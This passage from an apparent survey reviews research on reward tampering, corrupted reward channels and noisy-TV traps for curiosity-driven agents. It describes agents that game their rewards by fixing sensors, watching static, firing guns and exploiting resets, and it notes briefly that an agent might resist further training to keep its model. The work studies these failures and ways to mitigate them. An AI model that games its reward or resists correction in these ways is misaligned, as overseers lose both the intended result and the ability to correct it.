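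The agent goes wrong because it learns from every reward as if it were genuine, even when it knows that the sensor is stuck. The proposed remedy is to compare, for every state an action might lead to, the probability of observing each reward with the probability of that reward according to the agent's beliefs about utility. If the two differ, the action is forbidden. The agent therefore may not fix the sensor at 1, because it would be certain to observe 1 while believing there is only a 1/3 chance that losing is worth 1. Among the remaining actions, losing has an expected utility of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the program prefers the neutral outcome. The restriction also ensures that no permitted action changes what the agent expects to believe about utility, although the agent can still learn from the rewards it observes.

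In a toy test with 20 states, an ordinary agent always chose a state where the sensor showed the maximum reward. Under most settings, only states with an accurate sensor passed the restricted agent's check. The theory covers a single action followed by a single reward, and it leaves open how to give a realistic agent two sets of beliefs that agree whenever the sensor is accurate. The restriction also does not rule out a candidate utility function that values the displayed reward itself, which would fit any evidence, including evidence from a stuck sensor.

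### When the reward data may be corrupt

Everitt and Hutter assume that the sensor is accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. A year later, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) dropped this assumption. In one example, a house robot gets the maximum reward when it stands in the shower, because this short-circuits its reward sensor. The robot cannot tell whether showers are really that good, or whether the false reward is the one it gets for baking cakes.

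Regret measures an agent's performance by how much less true reward it gets than an agent that already knew the environment. If any kind of corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is provably at least half the highest worst-case regret any agent could have. To do much better, an agent needs some assumption about where the errors are.

Even if only a few states are corrupt, good states are common and the agent can move freely, an agent that treats reward as evidence can do almost as badly as one that pursues the observed reward directly. It works out which observed value most likely indicates a high true reward, but the state that shows this value may be corrupt. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues trace the problem to the agent learning a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing it observes elsewhere can contradict a false reading.

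Richer feedback can help by letting the agent learn about one state from another. Suppose there are two states, A and B, at most one of which gives false readings. The agent reads in both states that A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. These values must be right, because if either were wrong, both states would be giving false readings. An ordinary agent, which reads only A's value in A and B's value in B, would have three possibilities left: both are worth 0, both are worth 1, or only B is worth 1.

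More generally, if at most q states could be corrupt, the agent's average regret per step approaches zero when it can learn each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. Careful human evaluations delivered when the agent is back in the lab could meet this condition, as could stories about situations the agent is not in. Watching a person act may not be enough, since it mostly reveals the value of nearby states. Decoupled approval, a later training method, applies a similar idea to human feedback on actions.

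When such feedback is unavailable, choosing at random among good options can limit the damage. A quantilising agent finds all the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, picks one at random and stays there. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and the other assumptions hold, its average regret is at most about 0.06 per step, on a scale where the maximum reward is 1.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, and a few good tiles were worth 0.9. Over 100 runs, Q-learning, a standard method, averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.01. With a threshold of 0.8, the quantilising agent had about the same observed reward but a true reward of 0.77. Its results varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.32), as one would expect from an agent that sometimes picks the corrupt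 tile and stays on it.

### What a belief-based reward needs

Hibbard acknowledged that his proposal needs an accurate model, but argued in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent without one would have simpler and more serious problems. For example, it might mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot itself while drying its hair. This is a fair reply about models that are wrong in general, but it is weaker against a model that is good at everything except predicting when its own sensors mislead it, as in the last row of the table.

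*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, describes several ways such beliefs can go wrong. A model may treat different situations as the same, or keep old information after the world has changed. When observations conflict, the survey recommends that the model hold an explicitly ambiguous belief until the agent can look again, plan cautiously or fall back on a safe option. It found little direct research on how stale or poisoned memories affect the safety of world models.

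The reward function must also be able to interpret the agent's beliefs. Everitt and colleagues give the example of two models that are both 90% confident that the world is in the first of two states. One encodes this as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switched from the first model to the second, a reward function written for the first encoding would encourage the opposite behaviour. And if the reward function misinterprets some belief states, the agent can exploit the error by getting into those states.

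An agent might also alter its model until it believes in diamonds that do not exist. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on how it plans. If it takes into account that a changed model would change its later choices, it may want to preserve its current model, which could mean resisting further training. If it plans as though it will always use its current model, it has no reason to change or protect the model. Both results assume that the model is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. They also cover only deliberate interference, so training could still degrade the model by accident. Similarly, a history-based reward works only if the agent cannot edit the history.

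### Attempts to build one

Everitt and colleagues ended by calling for practical algorithms and tests. So far, no large trained agent appears to have been rewarded based on its own beliefs about the world, but several projects from 2026 implement parts of the idea.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes an agent that uses its current values to decide what to learn from. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, the agent briefly trains two copies of itself, one with that experience and one without. It scores both copies with its current estimate of future reward and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. In four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, this agent performed about as well as one trained on the true reward. One of the grid worlds was a version of rocks and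 diamonds in which a switch raises the observed reward for rocks to 10.

Another grid tests false observations directly. The agent's job is to water tomatoes, but stepping into a bucket makes every tomato look watered. The method worked only when the researchers supplied a model that tracked the real tomatoes, so they provided the accurate beliefs that Hibbard's agent would have to learn. The method also needs some initial data without reward hacking. Without such data in one grid, it did no better than the ordinary learner. On the robot tasks, it took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train.

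Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, defines harm by what happens to a person, not by a report of it. In his simulated world, people ask for water, which may be poisoned, and a network learns which actions are acceptable. The protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. His guarantees require a correct model of each action's consequences, and the world is small enough for 27 categories to cover every situation and action that matters.

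Work on language models has made more progress on reading beliefs than on using them to reward agents. In *Agent-BRACE* (2026), one model writes down what it believes about the environment and how sure it is, and its training reward depends partly on whether those statements are correct. A second model chooses the actions, but its reward still comes from the environment.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) derived a reward from a language model's internal representations. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to estimate whether the model had properly withdrawn or corrected a false claim. The full system, which also flags suspect claims and picks the best of 32 attempted fixes, reduced false claims by 58%. Ten of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims to begin with. During training,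 the probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so the model being trained could not raise its reward by changing its own representations, though it might still find wording that misleads the frozen copy. The probes also measure beliefs about whether a piece of text is true, so the experiment does not show what would happen with an agent that can tamper with its own observations.

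## Curious agents that hold the remote control to a noisy television

An accurate model protects Hibbard's agent from its own false observations, but not an agent whose reward is surprise. A curious agent may know exactly how a television works, including that every channel is equally likely to come up, and still earn a reward each time it changes the channel with the remote control.

Designers use intrinsic rewards, which an agent computes from its own experience, because many tasks give no feedback until the end. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for finding the exit of a large maze and 0 otherwise may never find it by chance, and then it has nothing to learn from. An intrinsic reward gives it feedback in the meantime. The designer wants the agent to explore or to find the exit, but the implemented reward is the size of the agent's prediction errors.

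### Paying an agent for its errors

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, computed this reward in three steps:

1. One network, φ, turns each image x into a shorter list of numbers, φ(x), called an embedding.
2. A second network, the forward model, takes the current image and the agent's action a and predicts the embedding of the next image.
3. The agent receives the surprisal of the embedding that actually follows, r = −log p(φ(x′) | x, a), and the forward model trains on the result.

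Because the forward model keeps training, the reward for walking down a corridor shrinks with each visit. Surprisal is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. An outcome to which the model assigned a probability of 1 gives a reward of 0 nats, and one to which it assigned a probability of 1/2 gives about 0.69 nats.

Suppose the button switches the television to one of 30 channels at random. A perfect model gives each channel a probability of 1/30, so the agent's reward is −ln(1/30) = ln 30, or about 3.4 nats, whichever channel appears. In general, the average reward under a perfect model is Σ p ln(1/p), the entropy of the transition, and further learning cannot lower it. With a discount factor of 0.99, pressing the button forever gives a total discounted reward of 3.4/(1 − 0.99), or about 340.

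Suppose a new corridor gives a curiosity reward of 10 nats on the first visit, and the reward halves with each later visit. The total over all visits stays below 20 nats, which the television gives in six presses. Reducing the weight on curiosity does not necessarily help. Even at a hundredth of the original weight, the television is worth 3.4, more than a single reward of 1 at the exit.

Burda and colleagues pointed out that something that isn't truly random can be just as unpredictable as a noisy television to an agent with a weak learning algorithm, a model that is too simple or a partial view of the world.

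In practice, the curiosity reward was the squared distance between the predicted and actual embeddings, which amounts to surprisal if errors follow a bell curve of fixed width. The best prediction is then the average of all the channels, and the reward is their variance. The television's appeal therefore depends more on how different the channels look than on how many there are. If every pair of channels is equally far apart, going from 2 channels to 30 raises the entropy almost fivefold but does not quite double the variance.

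### Fifty-four environments and a television

Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a juggling task, a walking ant, a two-player version of Pong and two 3D mazes. They also hid the end-of-game signal, since an agent can learn a lot about a game just from trying to stay alive.

They compared several choices of φ. Random features come from a network whose weights stay at their random initial values. Inverse-dynamics features come from a network that learns to infer which action led from one image to the next, so it tends to keep whatever the agent's actions affect. Agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games with inverse-dynamics features and in 70% with random features. In Super Mario Bros., an agent discovered 11 levels.

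These agents did well even though they never received the game score. Burda and colleagues suggested that this was because designers build games so that players see new things as they succeed. In Breakout, for example, hitting bricks leaves ever more complicated patterns, while losing all one's lives brings back the familiar full wall. Novelty did not always match the score, however. In ordinary Pong, the agent learned to keep the ball bouncing rather than to win. When a curious agent controlled both paddles, the rallies went on so long that the game's emulator began cycling randomly through background colours and stopped responding.

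None of the games showed the television effect, so Burda and colleagues built an environment to demonstrate it. They started with a maze of nine rooms and placed the agent in the room furthest from the goal. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Agents whose only reward was 1 for reaching the goal never found it, while agents with an added curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

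The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically with both random and inverse-dynamics features, although by the end of some runs the agent was reaching the goal consistently. Later papers sometimes overstate this result by describing an agent that changes channels forever.

### The agent that kept firing its gun

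In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) found similar behaviour without adding a television. They used 3D mazes from the simulator DeepMind Lab, whose standard set of nine actions includes firing a gun. Their baseline agent received a curiosity reward based on inverse-dynamics features. In mazes where goals were hard to reach, it learned to keep firing until it ran out of ammunition, because each shot produced images it could not predict. The same method had reached a 100% success rate in a fixed maze in another simulator, where the agent could only move forward and turn.

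The curious agent explored poorly even without its gun. In a test with no goals to find, it covered 72 cells of the maze, compared with 191 for an agent without any curiosity reward. When the researchers removed the firing action, it still covered only 87, compared with 217. Videos showed it staying close to walls with varied textures, perhaps because a small turn changes the view most there. The agent generates rewarding observations when it fires the gun, but at the wall it only selects them, since the textures are there whether or not it looks.

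Savinov and colleagues proposed rewarding the agent for observations that take effort to reach. The agent keeps a memory of up to 200 observations, which it clears at the end of each episode. A network compares the current observation with each one in memory and estimates the probability that a few steps, typically five, would be enough to get from one to the other. It learns this from the agent's own experience, using pairs of images that occurred close together or far apart in time. The bonus is

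b = α(β − C),

where C is close to 1 if the current observation is near the ones in memory, β is usually 0.5, and α sets the size of the bonus. If C is 0.1, the bonus is 0.4α, and the observation goes into memory. If C is 0.95, the bonus is −0.45α. Changing the channel or firing the gun leads to an observation only one step away, so it should earn nothing.

In the test without goals, the agent with this bonus covered 475 cells. It also did better when there were goals to find, each worth 10 points, in two-minute episodes. In mazes where the agent never started in the same room as the goal, it averaged 24.7 points, compared with 11.2 for the prediction-error agent and 8.6 for an agent without curiosity. A version that trained the comparison network during play, instead of beforehand, averaged 40.5.

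Savinov and colleagues then covered the lower right quarter of the agent's view with a simulated television. In some versions the picture changed only when the agent pressed a button, and in another the television showed new static at every step. The table gives average points in the mazes with distant goals. The last row shows results for an agent that gets a bonus for visiting new map coordinates, whatever it sees there.

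| Agent | No television | Button, 3 images | Button, 30 images | Button, static | Constant static |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No curiosity | 8.6 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| Prediction error | 11.2 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Reachability, network trained beforehand | 24.7 | 13.8 | 7.4 | 11.3 | 13.4 |
| Reachability, network trained during play | 40.5 | 20.5 | 16.8 | 12.5 | 26.0 |
| Map coordinates | 54.3 | 35.4 | 36.3 | 35.4 | 35.5 |

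The agent with the map-coordinate bonus lost about a third of its points, even though the television cannot affect that bonus. Part of the loss must therefore come from the screen blocking or confusing the agent's view. In an easier set of mazes, even the agent without curiosity fell from 27.0 points to between 8.5 and 11.6. Comparing agents in the same condition is more informative. Prediction error helped when there was no television and hurt in every version with one, although some differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The reachability bonus always helped, but with 30 images the version trained beforehand was only about a point ahead of no curiosity.

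### Features that leave out the noise

Another approach keeps the prediction-error reward but uses an embedding that excludes the noise. Inverse-dynamics features can exclude leaves blowing in the wind, because the leaves carry no information about what the agent just did. The method fails when the agent holds a remote control, because the change on the screen is evidence that the agent pressed the button. Training therefore favors features that include the screen, which the forward model then has to predict.

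*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) reports a trap of this kind in an ordinary Atari game, Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car around mazes, robs banks and drops dynamite to destroy police cars. Each time the car enters or leaves a maze, the banks reappear in random places. An agent with inverse-dynamics curiosity drove in and out continually while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it also could not predict. Some banks happened to reappear on top of the car, so the agent's score rose even as it covered less of the mazes, which made the score a misleading measure of its exploration.

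Ermolov and Sebe (2020), in *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, suggested a different embedding, in which the network is trained to give similar embeddings to images that occur within two frames of each other. Random television images that follow one another should then all end up near the same average embedding, which the forward model can predict. The argument is plausible, but they did not test it with a television.

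### Predicting a fixed network

In random network distillation, also from 2018, a fixed network with random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to produce the same list from the same observation. The agent's reward is the second network's error. Because the correct list depends only on the current observation, the second network never has to predict a random next observation.

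Distillation works on a television with 30 channels, because the second network eventually learns the right answer for all of them, but it works less well if the pictures never repeat. Mavor-Parker and colleagues gave agents in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders an extra action that replaced the next game frame with a random photograph from CIFAR-10, a large collection of small images. The action trapped both the distillation agent and the inverse-dynamics agent. The researchers concluded that distillation remains vulnerable when a trap contains many new observations. This test is closer to a delusion box than to a television in a room, because the photograph replaces everything the agent would otherwise see.

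### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues proposed estimating how much of the prediction error is due to noise and subtracting it. Their forward model has two outputs, a prediction of the next observation and an estimate σ² of how far off that prediction will be because of noise. For each part of the image, the reward is

r = e² − ησ²,

where e is the prediction error and η sets how much of the estimated noise to subtract. If the television produces an average squared error of 4 and the model correctly estimates σ² as 4, then with η = 1 the average reward is zero. A new corridor with the same error but an estimated noise of 0.5 pays 3.5.

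The model must not be able to excuse every error as noise. It therefore trains to minimise

e²/(2σ²) + (λ/2) log σ².

A higher σ² makes the first term smaller and the second term larger. The minimum is at σ² = e²/λ, so with λ = 1 the estimate settles at the average squared error. The researchers sometimes departed from these neutral settings. In the Mario and Space Invaders tests they set η to 2, so pure noise lowers the agent's reward once the estimate is accurate. In a grid world they replaced any negative reward with zero and set λ to 0.1, which would make the estimated noise ten times too high.

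With these settings, the agent explored grids of four and six rooms almost as well with a noise-triggering action as without one, while an ordinary prediction-error agent visited far fewer states when it had the action. The new agent also did better than its rivals in Mario and Space Invaders when the photographs were available, but distillation and inverse-dynamics features did better without them. In Bank Heist, noise subtraction made the car cover more of the maze but lowered its score.

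Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledged that the method may not separate noise cleanly from ignorance, and that its estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar places. This is a serious limitation for an exploring agent, which spends much of its time in such places.

### Remembering past surprises

*Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) rewards an agent for new kinds of surprise. The system takes the difference between another method's prediction, such as distillation's, and the observation. A memory of the current episode and an autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input) then reconstruct this difference. The reward is the reconstruction error, so a large surprise brings little reward if it resembles earlier ones. The autoencoder can also learn to pass random noise straight through, which lowers the reward for static.

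They tested the surprise memory in a 3D maze where the agent carried the television and could watch fresh static at any time. Finding a red box earned a reward of 1. Distillation with the surprise memory averaged about 0.9 over five runs, around 25% better than distillation alone. An agent without any curiosity scored 0.85, so in this maze the memory mainly undid the harm from curiosity. Both curious agents still got their highest intrinsic rewards from the static, but the memory made those rewards smaller.

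In a grid world with lava, where a perfect score is 100, an agent without curiosity averaged 78 and one with distillation averaged 25, with large differences between runs. Le and colleagues explained that curious agents moved towards the lava because the states near it were hard to predict, and died as a result. Adding the memory raised the average to 71.

### Paying for progress

A noisy television remains surprising, but the agent stops getting better at predicting it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) therefore proposes rewarding the agent for improvement in its predictions. Each time the forward model updates, a second network learns to estimate the logarithm of the error that the previous version would have made. The reward is this estimate minus the logarithm of the current error. If an update cuts the error in a corridor from 4 to 2, the reward is ln 4 − ln 2, or about 0.69.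 If the error stays at 4 in front of the television, the reward is zero. Lucky or unlucky guesses at the next channel can still push individual rewards above or below zero, but they average out. The paper also relates this reward to information gain, a measure of how much the agent learns.

One test used pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same 0, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The progress reward fell to about zero for both kinds of pair within roughly 150 training steps. The noise-subtraction reward took about 400 steps to do the same. Until then it was higher for the random pairs, so an exploring agent would have favoured noise.

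In a 3D maze with 2,176 possible states, the progress agent visited more states than any other method in both noisy settings. It averaged 1,434 when one wall displayed static and 1,340 when doing nothing brought up a random photograph. Without noise, the method that visited the most states, with 1,276, was one that rewards distance in time from remembered observations, much like the reachability bonus.

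Hou and colleagues also compared seven methods on a simulated car in a valley, measuring the share of possible positions and speeds that each agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra control froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. The table gives six of the results, averaged over five runs.

| What the agent gets rewarded for | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
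| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement among several forward models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Distance in time from remembered observations | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| Distillation error | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Prediction error in inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Inverse-dynamics features went from one of the best methods without noise to the worst with it, as one would expect when the agent controls the noise. Learning progress lost the least, but its lead over disagreement is uncertain because its results under noise had a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points. Without noise, four of the other six methods also explored more than it did. Noise subtraction did poorly even without noise, so this test may understate how well it can work. Part of each drop may also come from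 the frozen car, since an agent that uses the extra control by accident loses driving time.

### Looking for one goal instead of novelty

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that explores without a novelty bonus. The designer gives the agent one goal state, and it moves towards states whose embeddings resemble the goal's. At first, almost all states have embeddings like this. As the agent passes through states without finding the goal, training makes their embeddings less similar to the goal's, so the agent moves on to others.

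The researchers compared this agent with one that used random network distillation. In a maze of four rooms without distractions, the goal-seeking agent covered 0.90 of the state space and the distillation agent 0.82. When the environment included a noisy television that changed by itself, the figures were 0.36 and 0.91. When the researchers instead added an irrelevant feature that the agent could control, the figures were 0.40 and 0.65.

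Bastankhah and colleagues count lower coverage as better here, because much of the added state space is irrelevant to the task. Low coverage fits their explanation that the agent ignores distractions, but an agent that gets stuck would also have low coverage. Comparing success rates with and without the television would distinguish these explanations.

A goal-seeking agent can also pursue the wrong observations. In another experiment, the researchers gave a patch of floor in one room the same embedding as the goal. The agent visited that room much more often, and it frequently detoured to the patch even on trips that ended at the real goal.

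## Which rewards for surprise, information or predictability can be gamed

A television may slow a curious agent down because the reward is flawed or because the agent has not learned enough yet. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) sets learning aside and works out which behaviour would earn the most reward. Its main example is small enough to check by hand.

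### An alarm that may never ring

A machine has an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. On its first step, the agent chooses whether to inspect the machine or play with it, and it cannot switch later. If it inspects the machine, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but the machine's display stays blank from then on. If it plays with the machine, it learns nothing about the alarm on that step, but the display stays on and shows a coloured digit. The agent chooses the digit by pressing a button, and a fair coin flip decides the colour. In either mode, the steps after the first alternate between display steps and alarm steps, on which the agent finds out whether the alarm is ringing.

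The agent already knows how the display works and starts with a probability of 1/2 that the alarm never rings, 1/4 that it rings on the first alarm step, 1/8 that it rings on the second, and so on. A designer who wants the agent to learn about the machine would want the agent to inspect.

An agent rewarded for surprisal plays instead of inspecting. A fair coin flip has a surprisal of 1 bit. The first step gives an average of 2 bits in either mode, because the inspecting agent sees the answer and a random colour, while the playing agent sees a random colour and (on this step only) a random digit. After that, each display step gives the playing agent 1 bit and the inspecting agent none. With a discount factor of 0.9, the extra bits add up to 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.9²), or about 4.7.

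The alarm steps add to the difference. On the first alarm step, the playing agent assigns a probability of 1/4 to a ring, which gives an expected surprisal of 0.81 bits. Half the time, the inspecting agent already knows that the alarm will never ring, so its surprisal is 0. The other half of the time, it assigns a probability of 1/2 to a ring, which gives an expected surprisal of 1 bit, so its average is 0.5 bits.

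Viteri and colleagues call this the Shannon reward and find the same preference under several other rewards. The Square reward is the negative of the probability the agent had assigned to what it then saw. The agent gets −1 for a blank display it was sure of and −1/2 for a coin flip. Empowerment measures how much the agent's actions can influence a later observation. The agent controls the digit on an active display, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment at each display step, but it has no influence over a blank display or the alarm.

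A count-based bonus gives a reward of 1/√(N + 1) for an observation the agent has already seen N times. In this environment a blank display and a silent alarm count as the same observation, so an inspecting agent sees almost nothing else. Over 100 steps it receives at most about 20.6, while an agent that plays and always presses the same button receives at least 25.2. Playing also yields more over every other period of 64 steps or more. If the agent maximises its total over an endless run, the total is infinite whether it inspects or plays, so the bonus gives it no reason to prefer either.

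The table uses the paper's formulas for the other rewards, with a discount factor of 0.9. It also includes information gain about which world the agent is in.

| Reward | Inspect | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal (Shannon), in bits | 2.7 | 8.0 |
| Minus the predicted probability (Square) | −8.9 | −6.3 |
| Empowerment after the first step, in bits | 0 | 4.7 |
| Information gain, in bits | 1.7 | 1.3 |

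Under the first three rewards, playing is best for every discount factor between 0 and 1, so making the agent more patient does not help. The harm is permanent because the choice of mode in this example is, by design, permanent. An agent that could come back and inspect later might only lose time.

### Whether one agent's record could stand in for another's

Viteri and colleagues needed a standard independent of all these rewards to say that inspecting is the better exploration. They ask whether someone could use the record of everything an agent did and saw to produce a realistic record for an agent that had behaved differently. The person must follow a fixed rule, which may include coin flips, and isn't told which world is the real one.

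A record from an inspecting agent passes this test. We can use it to imitate a playing agent's record by copying the alarm observations and flipping coins for the colours on the display. The imitation has exactly the same probabilities as a real record from a playing agent, whether the alarm rings early, late or never.

The reverse fails because a fake inspection record must include whether the alarm will ever ring, which a playing agent that has heard nothing so far cannot determine. Always writing "no" is wrong if the alarm rings later, and always writing "yes" is wrong if it never rings. The best rule is to flip a coin, which is wrong half the time. Running the agent for longer does not help, because the alarm could still ring later.

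The distance between two probability distributions u and v is ½ Σ|u − v|, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. A rule's error is the largest such distance across all possible worlds. One policy explores at least as well as another if, for every length of the other's record, a long enough record of its own can bring this error as close to zero as desired. It explores strictly better if the reverse is not also true. An agent that inspects with probability s can imitate an inspection with an error of (1 − s)/2, so a surprisal-maximising agent, which never inspects, has an error of 1/2.

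### When information gain selects the best explorer

Surprisal attracts the agent to the display because it counts noise as well as information. The two parts can be separated:

expected surprisal = expected information gain + Σ w(ν) H(ν),

where w(ν) is the agent's belief in world ν and H(ν) is the entropy of the next observation if ν is the real world. On the first step, inspecting gives 2 = 1 + 1, since the answer is information and the colour is noise. Playing gives 2 = 0 + 2, and each later display step gives 1 = 0 + 1. An agent that cares only about the first term has no reason to watch the display.

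An agent rewarded for information gain inspects if it has any discount factor below 1 or if its reward stops after a fixed number of steps. It would eventually gain 2 bits in either mode, but it gains them sooner by inspecting.

Without discounting, this advantage disappears and both modes are worth exactly 2 bits. After the alarm has stayed silent for ten steps, a playing agent puts the chance that it will ever ring at only 1 in 1,025, and this chance keeps shrinking. The agent's average uncertainty approaches zero, even though there are always worlds in which the alarm rings later and the agent is wrong.

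This failure requires infinitely many possible worlds. Viteri and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many, and the agent initially gives each a nonzero probability, a strictly better explorer always has a higher undiscounted total of information gain. When one policy can learn everything that any other could, the agents with the highest total are exactly those that learn all of it. The proof works because a rule that does badly in one of finitely many worlds must also do noticeably badly on average.

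How much the tie matters depends on whether the designer cares about the worst case. If errors are averaged over the agent's starting beliefs, skipping the inspection does no harm in the long run, so an undiscounted reward for information correctly scores inspecting and skipping equally. This would not reassure a designer worried about a rare, late alarm.

Discounting can make an agent learn less, even when there are finitely many worlds. Suppose the agent can pull only one of two levers. The first reveals an unknown bit immediately, and the second reveals both that bit and another one, but only after ten steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second lever is worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.7 bits, compared with 1 bit for the first, so the agent pulls the first and never learns the second bit.

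Other ways of rewarding a change in beliefs are easier to game. One is to reward the total distance an agent's beliefs move, Σ|new − old|. Suppose there are sixteen equally likely worlds, each described by four bits. One option reveals all four bits at once. The other reveals three of them, one per step, and never reveals the fourth. Learning everything at once moves the right world from 1/16 to 1 and the other fifteen from 1/16 to 0, for a total of 15/8. Learning a single bit doubles half of the remaining probabilities and reduces the rest to 0, which is a movement of 1. Three bits therefore earn a reward of 3 without discounting, or 2.71 with a discount factor of 0.9, so the agent gives up the fourth bit to learn the others slowly. Information gain is 4 bits for the first option and at most 3 for the second, so an agent rewarded for it would choose to learn all four.

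Compression progress, a relative of the learning-progress reward, rewards an agent when an updated model gives a shorter description of its history. An agent might have two buttons, one that reveals an unknown bit and one that reveals a coin flip. Whatever appears first then repeats forever. A program that computes the reward from the history alone cannot tell the two kinds of bit apart. Viteri and colleagues show that for any such program, fixed in advance, the buttons can be wired so that an agent can earn the maximum reward while learning nothing. The result does not cover a program that is also given a list of the possible worlds.

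The researchers propose their own reward, which scores a policy directly on how well its record can imitate the records of others. In theory, this score rises whenever exploration strictly improves, but no algorithm can compute it in general. In a small planning study, a version of it selected three-step policies whose records were then used to imitate four-step ones. It did better than a standard belief-based reward in 18 of 22 sets of worlds, tied in two and lost in two. An earlier benchmark with sixteen targets produced no wins, and the researchers claim no general advantage.

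### Knowledge-seeking agents and noise

*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) describes an ideal agent, KL-KSA, designed around information gain. The paper shows that KL-KSA does not treat noise as information, avoids traps it could never leave, and learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take.

Earlier knowledge-seeking agents used the Shannon and Square rewards, which attract them to noise. The agent that Ring and Orseau recommended for its resistance to the delusion box has this problem. Its utility is −ρ(h), so it benefits from any history that was unlikely in advance. Ten coin flips reduce ρ(h) to about a thousandth of its value without ruling out any world.

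In deterministic worlds the noise term is zero, so surprisal and information gain are equivalent, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) shows that both kinds of agent eventually behave optimally, each by its own measure, in every computable deterministic world. Ring and Orseau's argument is therefore stronger if the agent's world is deterministic.

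*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) simulates a simplified KL-KSA, an agent that seeks information, in a maze. The agent found a tile that dispenses reward, ignored it and kept exploring. By step 440 it had discovered more than 90% of the maze. It was still gaining information from tiles it had already visited, because it estimated each tile's behaviour separately and every visit refined the estimate. An agent that had to estimate the odds of a random display would likewise learn a little from watching it, though less and less over time.

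The guarantee for KL-KSA is also limited, because it covers only what the agent could still do from its current position. An agent that chose to learn three of the four bits in the example above could then predict the result of every remaining action perfectly and still not know the fourth bit. The standard of Viteri and colleagues starts from the first step, so it counts the missed chance to learn the fourth bit.

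### The dark room

A designer could keep an agent from seeking out the television by rewarding predictable observations instead. The agent could then game the reward by staying in an empty room with the lights off, where its observations would be very predictable. The prediction-seeking agent in the delusion box similarly made its observations predictable by feeding itself a row of zeros.

Philosophers and neuroscientists call this the dark-room problem, and they raised it about people. According to the free-energy principle, a theory of the brain associated with Karl Friston, organisms act to minimise surprise. Critics asked why people don't then find a dark, unchanging room and stay there.

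Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, discussed the puzzle as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Defenders of the theory reply that surprise depends on what an organism expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* expresses this by distinguishing H[S], the entropy of the states an agent visits, from H[S|m], their long-term surprise given the agent's model m. Evolution and experience have given people a model in which they are fed, hydrated and usually not shut in the dark, so a dark room would surprise them.

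Suppose a fixed model gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and ten lit scenes 0.099 each. Each step in the dark then has a surprisal of 6.6 bits, against 3.3 for a lit scene, so an agent that minimizes surprisal leaves the dark room. But if the model keeps adjusting to what the agent sees, the probability of darkness soon rises to near 1 and its surprisal falls to near 0. The agent's expectations therefore keep it out of the dark only if some of them resist learning.

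The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith later repeated the objection and concluded that "there's more to life than" reducing surprise. The review *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* answers that he overlooked the role of the model, which differs between species and individuals, so what an organism minimises has to be worked out case by case. In *Controlled optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) replied to a new critique by Sun and Firestone.

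The reply answers the literal question about dark rooms, but its explanation depends mostly on what the model contains. If an organism's wants count as expectations, almost any behaviour can count as avoiding surprise. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes this dependence explicit. Minimising free energy leads an agent without built-in preferences only to a model that fits its world, while an agent with preferences also seeks the observations it prefers. A person therefore avoids long stays in a dark room that might suit a bat.

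For someone designing an agent, those preferences are another implemented reward on observations, so the agent could meet them by steering what it sees.

### Surprise-minimising agents in unstable worlds

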